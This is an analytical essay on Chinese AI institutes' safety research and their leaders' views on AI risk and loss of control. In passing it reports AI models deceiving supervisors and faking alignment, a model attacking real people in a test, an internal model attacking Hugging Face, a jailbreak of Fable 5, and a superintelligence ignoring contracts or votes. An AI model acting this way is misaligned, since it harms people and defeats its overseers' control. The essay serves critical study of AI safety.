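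| Average result | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | SafeWork-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (four tests) | 63.4 | 89.2 |
| Values (two tests) | 49.9 | 64.9 |
| General reasoning (five tests) | 61.2 | 68.9 |
| Instruction following (one test) | 86.3 | 74.9 |
| Confident but wrong answers when searching (lower is better) | 43% | 8% |

One of the safety tests rewards answering harmless requests, so the model didn't achieve these large gains by refusing everything. The headline improvement of 46.54 per cent in safety is evidently relative, as the average rose by 25.8 points. *SafeWork-R1* describes an 11.4-point fall in instruction following as "no significant drop", although following instructions is a large part of what makes a model controllable.

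The team also attacked the model and had its answers judged by the same safety verifier that had helped train it. When the researchers read some of the conversations themselves, they found occasional harmful content that the verifier hadn't scored as very harmful. They acknowledge this as a limitation of the method.

According to *SafeWork-R1*, safety and performance rose in tandem, "achieving" the law. The averages in the table show safety rising much more than reasoning. The base model scored 63.4 for safety and 61.2 for reasoning, slightly above the diagonal. Training added 25.8 points of safety and 7.7 of reasoning, a path at about 73 degrees. This put the model far enough above the diagonal that the law, taken literally, implies its level of safety is stalling innovation.

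Most of the laboratory's Western competitors also scored above the diagonal on the same tests. GPT-4.1 scored 84.1 for safety and 64.6 for reasoning, and Claude Opus 4 scored 75.3 and 72.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro was just below the diagonal, with 81.6 and 84.2. But two months later, Sun and colleagues used scores from a public benchmarking site to argue that leading models, including Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, were significantly more capable than they were safe. Both sets of scores may be accurate, but whether these models satisfied the law depended on who chose the tests.

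### "Make AI safe" or "make safe AI"?

Zhou has described the laboratory's aim as a shift from making AI safe to making safe AI. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Zhou named the SafeWork research as the main effort in that direction. *R²AI*, which Zhou co-wrote, explains the contrast most fully. It defines "Make AI Safe" as improving a model after its development, through fine-tuning, red teaming and guardrails, and describes this approach as reactive, expensive and poor at handling unknown risks. "Make Safe AI" means building safety in. Zhou and the co-authors want that safety to keep developing as an immune system does, by meeting new threats and learning from them.

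Their case that this could work in the long term is a short proof. Let A_t be the system at step *t*, M the set of conditions that count as safe, and 𝒞 the process that produces each new version:

- At some time t₀, the system is safe: A_t₀ ∈ M.
- If any version is safe, so is the next: A_t ∈ M ⇒ A_t+1 = 𝒞(A_t) ∈ M.
- Therefore every version from t₀ onwards is safe.

The logic is sound, but the second line assumes nearly everything that safety researchers are trying to achieve, and that assumption must hold for every upgrade. If each upgrade independently had a 99 per cent chance of staying safe, the chance of getting through 100 upgrades safely would be about 37 per cent. After a failure, Sun and colleagues' system would stop, redefine what counts as safe and rebuild from trusted earlier versions. That helps only if the failure leaves time to do so, and they warn that a single catastrophic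 failure could be irreversible.

SafeWork-R1 is also an odd example of making safe AI, because designs that are meant to be safe from the start usually involve a new architecture, and the team began with Alibaba's finished model. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds no obvious fundamental difference between how SafeWork-R1 was trained and how other developers train leading models.

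The laboratory attempted one in September 2026. *Safin-1* (2026), a report to which Zhou contributed, restates the principle that safety "should be an intrinsic property of the model itself". The team gave two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models a kind of memory by modifying them to store and retrieve earlier internal states. It then froze each model and trained one extra memory, the "Safety State", on about 1,900 harmful and harmless requests. The model uses this memory as needed while it writes.

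In the larger model, the average success rate of attacks fell from 5.9 to 2.8 per cent, but the average capability score also fell, from 82.1 to 78.6. The smaller model had a similar but milder trade-off, so safety and capability did not rise together in either model. The Safety State is detachable, and the team added it after the rest of the training, so anyone able to alter the model's files could presumably remove it. The team calls the work only an initial exploration.

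A month later Zhou and colleagues returned to improving finished models, with much of the work now automated. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attacks a model, tries ways of retraining it against the attacks that worked, and repeats the process on the improved version. The researchers applied it to four models, including Safin-1. On the hardest attacks, which were of a kind the training hadn't covered, the average success rate fell from 86 to 31 per cent. The average score on a difficult science test barely changed (78.7 before, 78.8 after), though one model lost five points, and all four became slightly worse at following instructions. Retraining against known attacks is close to what *R²AI* criticises as making AI safe after it has been built, but the gains against unfamiliar attacks suggest that this approach is less brittle than Zhou and his co-authors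 had feared.

*ReSI* also contains the nearest thing to an answer on the problem of scale, although Zheng and colleagues don't present it as one. A retrained model replaces the current one only if it passes three tests:

- It is safer than the current model.
- It answers harmless requests about as readily as the original model did.
- It follows instructions about as well as the original model did.

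Each test compares safety with safety or capability with capability, so nobody has to decide how many points of safety a point of capability is worth. Comparing with the original model also stops small losses from building up over many rounds. But the tests no longer require safety to keep pace with capability. Even if the next base model were far more capable, a tiny improvement in its safety would pass the first test.

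## Do the institutes' leaders think AI could escape human control?

The heads of these institutes publicly disagree. Zhu Songchun of BIGAI thinks talk of human extinction is largely start-up marketing. Zeng Yi, who leads the two Beijing safety bodies, thinks extinction is a real possibility and that people will be safe in the long run only if they learn to live with machines smarter than they are. Huang Tiejun, chairman of BAAI, has written about machines surpassing people since 2015, sometimes hopefully and sometimes not. Zhou Bowen's laboratory in Shanghai counts power-seeking by AI as crossing its red line.

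This range of opinion suggests that the Party hasn't settled the question. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting official guidelines but have considerable leeway where top-level policy is unclear. Official documents call for preventing loss of control, and none of these men calls the danger imaginary. They differ over how large it is and who benefits from talking about it.

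### Extinction as a sales pitch

In a speech published by the Chinese science outlet 知识分子 in July 2026, BIGAI's director, Zhu, argues that companies have used three misjudgements about technology to attract investment. The first is that large language models amount to AGI. The second is that AGI will emerge by itself if developers keep adding data, parameters and computing power. The third is what he calls the "human crisis narrative", in which AI may wipe out humanity.

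In Zhu's account, this narrative led to new research institutes, petitions from scientists, and summits in Britain, Seoul and Paris. Looking back, he considers it largely a marketing strategy of some AI start-ups, since the more powerful and dangerous a company makes its technology sound, the more easily it attracts capital and keeps its valuation high.

Zhu's main example is Anthropic. He says the company declared its model Mythos 5 too powerful and risky for the public, used the resulting scarcity to interest investors, and then moved to list its shares at a valuation of a trillion dollars. He says the industry calls this "Oppenheimer-style marketing", after the physicist who led the building of the first atomic bomb. Zhu adds that safety and regulation do matter, but he objects to exaggerating the problem into a threat of extinction.

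This suspicion is reasonable. When a company withholds a model, outsiders can't easily check how dangerous it is, so the public has to rely on the seller's description. A general slowdown could also suit companies that are already ahead. *A社“AI末日”资本黑手被揪出，炒作焦虑为IPO圈钱！难怪仇视DeepSeek开源* (梦瑶, 2026) reports that the American investor Michael Burry made this point in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to slow down together. Burry doubted that current models were dangerous enough to need a slowdown, and suspected that one would give companies a flattering excuse if their models stopped improving.

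Western critics on the left have made much the same case. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really telling investors how important their work is, and that the fantasy distracts from harm AI is already doing. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) makes the commercial point more mildly, arguing that such warnings can also advertise the technology's power.

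Zhu's speech also contains the premises of a technical argument, though he doesn't put them together. He says that true intelligence comes from inner values and that language models only match statistical patterns. If he is right, a language model has no purposes of its own that might lead it to seize control. But BIGAI wants its agents to have purposes of their own, so the danger Zhu plays down would grow as his institute succeeded.

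### What a commercial motive can show

A commercial motive is a reason to give a warning little weight, but not a reason to believe the opposite. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. If the company would announce a danger whether or not there was one, its announcement isn't evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 10 per cent.

A warning that costs the speaker something is different. Suppose people give such a warning in 50 per cent of cases where the danger is real and in only 10 per cent of cases where it isn't. Then:

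P(danger | warning) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.36

The numbers are invented, but they show why it matters which warnings were expensive to give. The events of 2026 include both kinds.

Some of Anthropic's conduct supports Zhu. 虎嗅's *Anthropic伪人公司* (2026) reports that the company promised not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models, then later deleted the firm commitment. Tom Brown, one of its founders, presented self-improving AI as a selling point for the share listing. The listing raised a world-record 93.5 billion dollars in November, according to a history of the company by 无限研究所, so the warnings evidently didn't deter investors.

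Other episodes are hard to explain as salesmanship. Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a report by The Information, describes a private meeting at which a director proposed a cheerful publicity campaign about AI's benefits, such as drug discovery. Amodei refused, saying that the technology raised more existential questions. The director's proposal suggests that gloom was not obviously the best way to sell AI. However, Anthropic later ran a television advertisement during the World Cup that opened with gloomy images, including a row of gravestones.

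The company's restraint has also lost it business. 无限研究所 recounts that Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by 2022 but held it back because Amodei feared an uncontrolled race. OpenAI, wrongly believing that a launch was imminent, rushed out ChatGPT and drew worldwide attention. Zhu says in his speech that in June 2026 the American government, citing national security, required Anthropic to suspend all overseas access to Mythos 5 and another advanced model. Zhu treats this as proof that AI has become a strategic resource. But it also means that a government judged the models powerful enough to restrict, which counts against the view that the company's talk of danger was mostly a way of creating scarcity.

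Phoenix Technology reported on a September discussion of the warnings among TechCrunch editors. Kirsten Korosec thought the warnings might be sincere and still serve the companies' interests, because investors may take danger as a sign of technical leadership. Anthony Ha pointed out that one of Anthropic's alignment leaders had put the risk of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 per cent without a calculation that anyone could check. Ha gave more weight to a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic over the risk, because he had given up his job for his opinion. Sean O'Kane added that the recent incidents, including an attack by an internal OpenAI model on the AI platform Hugging Face, looked more like the work of companies that didn't fully understand their models than like carefully packaged publicity.

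AISI is a British government body with no shares to sell, so its discovery that Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people during a test supports O'Kane. None of these incidents came close to threatening humanity, so Zhu could accept that they all happened and still object to the word "extinction". But the incidents show that models can act outside the limits their operators intended, which is the part of the warning that matters most for regulation now.

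Zhu's test also applies to him, because BIGAI promotes a rival route to AGI and has affiliated companies with outside investors. He has something to gain if investors conclude that language models are overrated. Chinese scientists who emphasise danger can have commercial interests too. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who said in 2022 that people had already lost control of AI while it was still rudimentary, is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security. These interests don't make Zhu or Zhang wrong.

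### Huang Tiejun's spears and shields

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces Huang's worries to an article he wrote in 2015, six years before Anthropic was founded, so Anthropic's marketing can't have inspired them. In the article, Huang argued that nothing fundamental prevented people from building a "superbrain", by physically copying the human brain or by simulating it. Such a machine could work without rest, cooperate on any scale and improve itself. Huang hoped it would be less narrow-minded than humanity and allow people to join a grander course of evolution. He admitted that he might be too optimistic and that such machines could be angels or devils.

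In 2021 Huang and six co-authors published one of the first substantial Chinese discussions of the risks of AGI. They identified three sources of danger: models that people can't interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and the "uncontrollability of consciousness". Their remedies included understanding AI systems better, aligning and controlling them, and standardising how developers build them. The essay's criticism that the paper is muddled in places has some merit. Huang and his co-authors recommend developing humanlike consciousness in one passage but treat consciousness as a means of evading control in another. They also propose evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AGI human values, then say this would be extremely difficult without emulating a whole brain.

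Huang also distinguishes sudden dangers such as the atomic bomb, which people notice at once, from slow ones such as pollution from chemical fertiliser. He counts the flood of low-quality text from language models among the slow dangers. The distinction is useful because a gradual loss of control might never produce an event alarming enough to make anybody act.

Huang has supported both slowing AI development and speeding it up. He signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in developing models larger than GPT-4. By 2025 he was arguing that nobody should blunt a spear for fear of its sharpness, and that people should make stronger shields instead. This works as advice about hackers or terrorists who use AI as a weapon, but it is less helpful about loss of control, because the AI itself could then choose targets and study the defenses against it.

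He has also called for as much investment in dealing with risks as in development, but doubted that it would happen. The essay notes that BAAI itself has not been a major producer of safety research, which supports his doubt. BAAI has shown some interest, however. At its conference in June 2026, it released an agent for identifying harmful proteins, according to 智东西's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体，图灵奖得主：2050机器智能将主宰世界* (2026). In an opening talk there, the American cryptographer Whitfield Diffie predicted that machine intelligence would be running the world by 2050. Huang has long expected AGI in about 2045, and in 2024 he wondered what would then be left for people to do.

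### Zeng Yi's red lines

Zeng is much blunter than Zhu. At the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026, he said that the risk of AI replacing people and causing their extinction had always existed, and that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI. The news site Guancha, which reported his remarks, introduced him as a professor at Renmin University and the head of Beijing-AISI. In January, *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, published a dialogue with him about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence.

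In the lecture slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng says that an AI able to evolve by itself might exploit human limitations to reach its goal, change the goal, or deceive and destroy people without their noticing. His first response is a set of red lines, including one that people must not give up "meaningful and sufficient human control".

Unusually, Zeng wants red lines for people as well as machines. On a slide showing an experiment in which someone controlled three simulated aircraft through a brain interface, he asks whether human control is bringing catastrophe. Human control is necessary for safety but doesn't guarantee it, because a person fully in charge of a system can still use it to do something terrible.

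Zeng calls risk prevention "passive" and wants to move on to an "active" approach that improves how people and AI live together. The practical reason is that a red line protects people only while somebody can see an AI crossing it and stop the system, and a superintelligence might prevent people from doing either.

### Co-alignment, step by step

*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), first titled *Redefining Superalignment*, sets out the fullest version of this programme. Zeng and colleagues first argue that training on human feedback will fail with a superintelligence, because people can't reliably rate work they don't understand. One proposed solution is to have a weaker AI supervise a stronger one. In an early experiment, GPT-4 kept much of its ability when supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2. Zeng and colleagues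 object that the stronger model might learn to deceive its supervisor, and that a real superintelligence might see no reason to keep learning from a weaker model.

Their alternative has three parts:

1. **Outside oversight.** Automated tests look for differences between the AI's values and people's, find the cause and correct it. Developers adapt the safeguards to each stage of the AI's development, and people make the final decisions. The tests should use methods that people can interpret, because good behaviour alone might be an act.
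2. **Inner alignment.** Developers give the AI a sense of itself, starting with its body, its experiences, its abilities and the effects of its actions on others. It then learns to infer what others think and to share their feelings. Zeng and colleagues expect moral intuition, moral reasoning and finally unprompted altruism to grow from this.
3. **Joint adjustment.** Once AI reaches the level of AGI, people and machines design shared values together, and both sides change. People would take on duties such as respecting an AI's privacy. The AI would accept duties of altruism and safety.

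The first steps use two forms of alignment, each meant to compensate for the other's weaknesses. Oversight alone produces a machine that follows rules it doesn't understand and fails in situations they don't cover. Inner alignment is risky without oversight because the ability to infer what people are thinking is as useful for manipulation as for kindness, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. They also want outside guidance for moral dilemmas, in which an AI's own sense of justice may not match what people want.

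Zeng and colleagues also insist that developers instil empathy early, while they can still control AI, much as parents teach a small child. They hope that a machine which remembers being weak will be considerate towards the weak when it becomes strong. Many people do not turn out this way despite having been weak as children, but starting early is still good advice because developers can correct mistakes only while they have control.

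Here "co-alignment" goes further than the two-way alignment in BIGAI's game with the scouts, where the commander's priorities stayed fixed, because Zeng wants human values to change. Zeng and colleagues see no reason why a superintelligence should keep to conventional human values, and they expect it to ask for rights, including a right to exist. They concede that there is "no guarantee" of harmony and that failure by either side would ruin the arrangement.

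The programme has government funding; Zeng and colleagues acknowledge support from a Beijing municipal science project. Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established* lists combining outside supervision with inner mechanisms among the laboratory's research objectives. The laboratory also promises a superintelligence in "harmonious coexistence" with humanity. This is compatible at first with its goal of controllable AI, but if the superintelligence eventually helps to write the rules, people will control it only to the extent that it agrees.

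### What Wang Yangming contributes

Zeng takes the idea of inner alignment partly from Wang Yangming (1472–1529), a Confucian philosopher who taught that everyone innately knows right from wrong. Wang summed up his teaching in four sentences. Zeng and colleagues apply the first three to today's AI, and the fourth fits the "moral AI" that Zeng hopes to build.

| Wang's teaching, in paraphrase | Its application to AI |
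|---|---|
| The mind in itself has neither good nor evil | An untrained model has neither |
| Good and evil appear when intentions form | Training on human data brings in both |
| Innate moral knowing recognises good and evil | Training on human feedback tries to teach this, but the model lacks real understanding |
| Moral practice means doing good and removing evil | A moral AI would act well without waiting for instructions |

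The third row contains the main argument. Zeng and colleagues argue that moral knowledge requires understanding, that understanding requires thinking, and that a machine can think only if it has a sense of self. For the last step they cite Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", and say that a machine that only repeats other people's thoughts has no "I" to do the thinking.

Descartes doesn't help them much. He argues that anyone who is thinking can be sure of existing, but this doesn't show that a thinker must first have a sense of self. A system might reason very well about ethics without a sense of self, and another might have a vivid one and use it to put itself first.

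Wang is more useful because his philosophy explains why Zeng finds rule-following inadequate. Wang held that knowledge and action belong together, so somebody who knows that a deed is wrong and does it anyway doesn't fully know it. A chatbot that can recite the objections to blackmail and then commits it would be a good example. But Wang thought people already possess moral knowledge and have to clear away the selfish desires that obscure it. A machine may have no such knowledge to uncover, so developers would have to build it in, and Wang's philosophy describes that goal without explaining how to reach it.

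### Whose values win?

Co-alignment needs a rule for conflicts. Imagine a scale from 0 to 10 for some disputed value, such as how far people should give up comfort for the sake of other beings. People start at *h* = 0 and the AI at *a* = 10. If alignment means agreement, its measure is the gap between them:

gap = |a − h|

The gap closes if the AI moves to 0, if people move to 10, or if they meet in between. By this measure, an AI that persuaded everyone to adopt its opinion would be perfectly aligned. A superintelligence would presumably be very persuasive, so co-alignment needs a way to tell an honest change of mind from a manipulated one.

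Zeng has good reasons not to fix *h* permanently. Human values have changed over the centuries, often for the better, and people in different cultures still disagree about them. An AI locked into the values of any one period would have preserved that period's worst prejudices. But moral progress among people has usually involved argument between parties of roughly similar intelligence, and changing *h* in this way would not.

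Part of the answer may be to make a few values non-negotiable. Zeng and colleagues mention "inviolable red lines", such as human safety, but they also want AI to reconstruct its own safety boundaries as human values evolve, and they don't say which boundaries it may move. The obvious hard case is switching an AI off. People make that decision under outside oversight, but under the shared values of the third step, the AI may have a protected existence and a say in the matter. Somebody must also decide when an AI is advanced enough to pass from one regime to the other, and the AI would have a stake in that decision.

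Verifying that an AI has real empathy is just as difficult, because one that imitates empathy would behave the same way in most tests. Zeng and colleagues note that current models already deceive people and sometimes only pretend to share the values their trainers want. Researchers might eventually use interpretable methods to tell real empathy from imitation, but they would first need to know what empathy looks like inside an artificial network.

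For safety, though, it may not matter whether the machine feels anything. A surgeon can be entirely reliable without feeling much, and strong sympathy for a patient can even make a surgeon faint. Overseers need to know whether the AI will protect people when doing so is to its own disadvantage and nobody is watching. They could look for evidence of that without settling whether the machine is conscious.

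An AI's empathy might also be too narrow, even if it is real. Zeng and colleagues trace human morality back to the care that mammals give their young, which gradually extended to mates, relatives and larger groups. The same care makes a bear with cubs dangerous to hikers. An AI that felt deeply for other AIs, or for its owner, could be a threat to everyone else.

### A contract with a superintelligence

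A Fudan University report tries to answer the question of who decides. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, written for the Shanghai conference where Xi spoke, propose an "intelligent contract" between people and artificial superintelligence (ASI). Yang Qingfeng's team works at a university, outside the AGI institutes, but shares Zeng's belief that one-way alignment isn't enough. Unlike Zeng, the team describes a procedure:

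1. The AI monitors its interactions for signs of moral difficulty.
2. If the difficulty passes a threshold, it stops and calls on a separate logic module.
3. The module isolates any orders that contradict each other.
4. A committee of philosophers, lawyers and AI scientists, with input from the public, makes a final ruling.
5. The ruling becomes a new rule in the system.

The second step relies on a measure of surprise. The AI compares how well it predicts each piece of incoming text with how well a reference model does, and adds up the differences:

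F = Σ_t [ln q(x_t) − ln p(x_t)]

Here *p* is the probability the AI gave each piece of text *x_t*, and *q* is the probability the reference model gave it. The AI stops when F exceeds a limit that people set. For example, if the AI gives each of three words a probability of 0.1 and the reference model gives each 0.4, each word adds about 1.39 to F. F is then about 4.2, so the AI would stop if the limit were 4.

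This would detect unfamiliar text more reliably than moral conflict. The machine might stop at an obscure dialect but continue through a fraud described in ordinary business language. Even if the system met its target of catching more than 90 per cent of moral conflicts, it could miss nearly one in ten, and those would never be reported to the committee.

The third step deals with contradictory orders. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a system that accepts two incompatible orders could justify any action. Yang Qingfeng's team uses a logic with four values, in which a statement can be true, false, both or neither. The module marks the contradiction as "both" and keeps it from affecting the rest of the system's reasoning. In the team's example, one rule requires breaking down a door to rescue somebody, and another forbids damaging property.

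The system and the person behind the door then both wait for the committee. Delaying a decision is harmless when the question can wait, but in an emergency it amounts to choosing one side. The procedure would need default rules for urgent cases, and writing them means settling many of the conflicts in advance.

Up to this point, people have final authority. But the team gives a superintelligence the same vote as a human on changes to the contract. It reasons that an unequal contract would really be a command, that commands depend on force, and that a superintelligence would have no reason to obey because it would be far stronger than people. The equal vote contradicts the promise of ultimate human authority, since whoever can change the contract can change the committee's powers. Votes would also be hard to count if the AI could copy itself.

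Equality doesn't solve the problem of force either. A superintelligence strong enough to ignore a command could also ignore a vote it had lost. It would keep to the contract only if it already valued doing so, so someone would have to align it before it signed.

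## What does "autonomy" mean when they speak of the nation?

Zhu Songchun applies *zizhu* (自主) to countries as well as machines. When officials apply it to countries, they usually mean technological independence. Johnson quotes Xi telling the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, in April 2025 that China should build AI hardware and software that is *zizhu* and controllable. Zhu also wants China's ideas to be independent.

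In an essay for *People's Daily*, which China Military Online reposted in October 2026, BIGAI's director writes that the U (knowledge) and V (values) functions of his AGI theory can describe a whole civilisation as well as a single agent. He says that modern China learned much of its knowledge from the West, especially science and technology, but kept its own values. By this reasoning, a country is autonomous much as a machine is, when it works out what to do from its own values instead of waiting for somebody else to set the task.

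### "Independence of thought"

Zhu made his case in a keynote at a Peking University forum on 11 January 2025. According to Yuan, who also interviewed him, Zhu called "independence of thought" (思想自主) the precondition for innovation in science and technology. He said the competition between countries over general AI was about technical ability, but even more about confidence and "control of the narrative" (叙事权).

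Zhu argued that belief in America's technological lead is self-fulfilling. In his account, Americans present big data, computing power and chips as barriers that other countries can't overcome. People elsewhere believe this, so their companies invest cautiously and innovate slowly. International investors instead fund American technology giants, which spend the money on research and equipment, and the gap widens. He added that some Chinese social-media accounts make the problem worse by exaggerating America's lead.

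Zhu argued that China should stop reacting to foreigners and follow the principle "you do you, and I'll do me", as CSET's translators put it. The original is Mao Zedong's maxim about war, more literally "you fight your way, I'll fight mine". Zhu blamed imitation for the "Battle of the Hundred Models" of 2023, in which Chinese companies rushed out similar language models and, in his view, wasted a great deal of money. He also wanted new ways of evaluating and rewarding researchers.

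Part of this argument soon held up. Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that seemed to rival ChatGPT but had cost less than $6 million to develop, according to BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破*, a web page that reproduces a feature from the journal *Science*. The barriers were evidently lower than many people had thought.

But the chip shortage is real. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, a 2026 commentary from the Washington think tank, explains that American export controls and smaller budgets make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to match American ones in computing power. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the researcher Kristy Loke mention in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) that the United States has put BAAI, one of the institutes, on its Entity List, which restricts what American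 suppliers can sell it.

DeepSeek's success is also awkward for Zhu because it was a success for large language models, which he considers a false path to AGI. The Chinese companies nearest the frontier have mostly made the American method cheaper. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of training their models on the output of Anthropic's, though Brookings thinks this explains only part of their progress. Model size has also become a source of national pride. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, celebrates China's Kimi K3 as the world's largest open-source model, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

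Zhu's own ideas are hard to classify as Chinese or foreign. He took his doctorate at Harvard under the mathematician David Mumford, who, like Zhu, wants AI modelled on the top-down structure of the human brain. At the University of California, Los Angeles, he led two American research programmes in which he worked on machines that pursue goals in the real world. CSET thinks this work shaped his beliefs about how to build AGI. This history is a problem for his advice that China should end its dependence on foreign ideas, since his own programme would have looked very different without them. It doesn't make his judgement less independent, because someone can adopt a foreign idea for good reasons.

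### A "Chinese narrative" of AGI

In July 2026 Zhu, BIGAI's director, turned this argument about confidence into a history of American strategy. He was speaking at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, two days after Xi's keynote there. In his account, globalisation was the dominant story until Donald Trump's election in 2016, after which the United States needed a new way to stay ahead of China and settled on AGI. He said Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington have since worked together, using talk of an AGI race to attract capital from around the world. Zhu believes Washington tolerates the resulting bubble because the data centres, power lines and skilled people will still be in America after it bursts. He compares them to the fibre-optic networks that outlasted the dotcom crash.

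Zhu concludes that China needs "strategic initiative" (战略主动) and a "Chinese narrative" (中国叙事) of AGI. Chinese commentators often complain that foreign suppliers have the country by the throat. *WAIC 2026｜朱松纯：通用智能，必须先回答“何以为人”* (肖, 2026) reports Zhu's reply that the real chokepoint is above the neck, in how people think. He said that the Chinese explain concepts that Americans propose. In 2025 he had mostly worried that the American narrative discouraged investment. In 2026 he said that a country's standing in the age of AI depended on controlling the narrative as well as its own hardware and software.

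Four American companies have announced 650 billion dollars of AI spending for this year alone, according to Brookings. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke support a milder version of Zhu's suspicion. They write that American companies invoke a race with China when they ask for more energy infrastructure, lighter regulation and access to copyrighted data. Talk of a race is therefore useful to these companies, but that doesn't show that Washington planned a bubble. The Brookings commentary treats the spending more as a risk to the American economy than as a trap for everyone else's money.

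Zhu also said that the turmoil in technology shares that July confirmed his 2025 doubts about big models. A fall in share prices may mean that investors paid too much, but it provides very little evidence about which methods lead to AGI.

He has been less specific about what the Chinese narrative would contain. His main candidate is "social intelligence", the ability to live among other people, with their roles, organisations and rules. He considers foreign systems weak at this. In 2025 he called for large simulations of society as a way to find forms of government suited to China. A Wuhan institute, which CSET traces to November 2022, is building one. According to 肖, the simulator now draws on real city districts and anonymised data on a population in the millions. Officials in Wuhan and on the Three Gorges waterway have used it for tasks such as easing traffic, warning of risks and assessing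 policies.

In his October essay, Zhu goes much further, claiming the simulator shows that Eastern and Western civilisations are products of one evolutionary process under different conditions. If his team wrote a single model with adjustable settings and then found settings whose results resembled each civilisation, they assumed the common origin rather than discovered it.

### What happened to Anthropic's models in June 2026?

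Zhu's best evidence against relying on American AI is the June order that made Anthropic suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on national security grounds. In BIGAI's text of his July speech, he says the order applied to all overseas users and concludes that other countries can no longer rely on American models.

He has the month, the models and the official reason right. But according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order applied by nationality rather than location. It covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for all customers, so Americans lost access too, as *US government forces Anthropic to pull its advanced AI models* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported the next day. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s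 top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) added that the company considered the order disproportionate.

The reason also seems to have been narrower than Zhu implies. The government gave no details in its letter, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round Fable 5's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the method found a few minor, known software flaws, which the company said other public models could find without a jailbreak.

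Given this background, the order looks more like an emergency measure than a settled policy of keeping AI for Americans. Still, the government did single out foreigners, and Anthropic had to switch the models off the day it received the letter. A hospital in Brazil that relied on Fable 5 would have had no time to prepare. Zhu's practical conclusion still holds even though he describes the event inaccurately, but an American hospital would have had the same reason to keep a backup.

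### "Two bombs, one satellite"

In March 2023, almost two years before his speech about confidence, Zhu submitted a proposal at the CPPCC meeting in Beijing for the state to treat AGI as a modern "two bombs, one satellite". The phrase refers to the programme in which China, then poor and isolated, developed nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite between the 1950s and the 1970s. The programme is still the standard Chinese example of what the state can achieve by concentrating on one goal.

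ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’* translates a report of the proposal. Zhu called AGI the information technology equivalent of an "atomic bomb". He expected it to transform military affairs, industry, social governance and "cognitive confrontation", roughly the struggle to influence what people think. He said that if China were the first to build a truly general agent, it would hold the "ace in the hole" of international competition. He asked for national planning of AGI research, industry and investment funds, all under domestic control and covering the whole chain of development. To show the urgency, he cited American spending, including the $10 billion Microsoft was about to add to its investment in OpenAI.

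This request came from one of many advisers, and others that week also asked for help with something close to their own work. Zhou Hongyi, who founded a cybersecurity company, wanted the state to support a Chinese answer to Microsoft and OpenAI. Liu Qingfeng, who runs a voice-recognition software company, wanted a public computing platform. CSET writes that Zhu presented his comparison to "high-level state bodies", in the plural, so he may have repeated it elsewhere. The science ministry approved BIGAI's state key laboratory the same year, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign, as of September 2025, of a national programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb.

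The proposal is hard to reconcile with some of Zhu's later statements. In 2023 he warned that the gap with the United States might widen, and in 2025 he complained that talk of America's lead damaged other countries' confidence. In 2026 he accused Anthropic of "Oppenheimer-style marketing", although he had himself compared AGI to the atomic bomb when seeking public funding. He could fairly reply that he was referring to AGI's strategic importance and had never said it might kill everyone. Still, a dramatic comparison may influence officials deciding what to fund much as it influences investors.

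### Different words for different audiences

On its English home page, BIGAI promises agents "for lifting humanity" and describes itself as "bridging East and West". The page's newest posts date from June 2023, three months after Zhu told the CPPCC about the ace in the hole. Early 2025 allows a closer comparison, because Zhu spoke in Beijing in January and the *Science* feature appeared in March. BIGAI and Peking University supported the feature, which BIGAI's Chinese site presents as *Science* reporting a Chinese breakthrough, with the support acknowledged at the end.

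| Subject | Beijing forum and interview, January 2025 | *Science* feature, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Big data and computing power | Americans use them to discourage rivals and attract capital | AI that depends on them isn't truly intelligent |
| Chinese philosophy | A source of world-class technology | A guide to making AGI behave in ways that benefit people |
| Purpose | Self-reliance and Chinese-style modernisation | "Lifting humanity" |
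| Safety | The Tong Test can help with safety and governance | Agents should gain freedom only after proving safe and controllable |

Most of these are differences of emphasis. Zhu could believe both that big models are a poor route to AGI and that Americans profit from promoting them. A government can want to be first with a technology that helps everybody, as governments often do with vaccines. The Chinese version of the feature also includes the promise to improve the welfare of all humanity, so BIGAI isn't hiding its universal mission from Chinese readers. That version calls BIGAI a "new-type research and development institution" where the English has "non-profit", but both labels are true.

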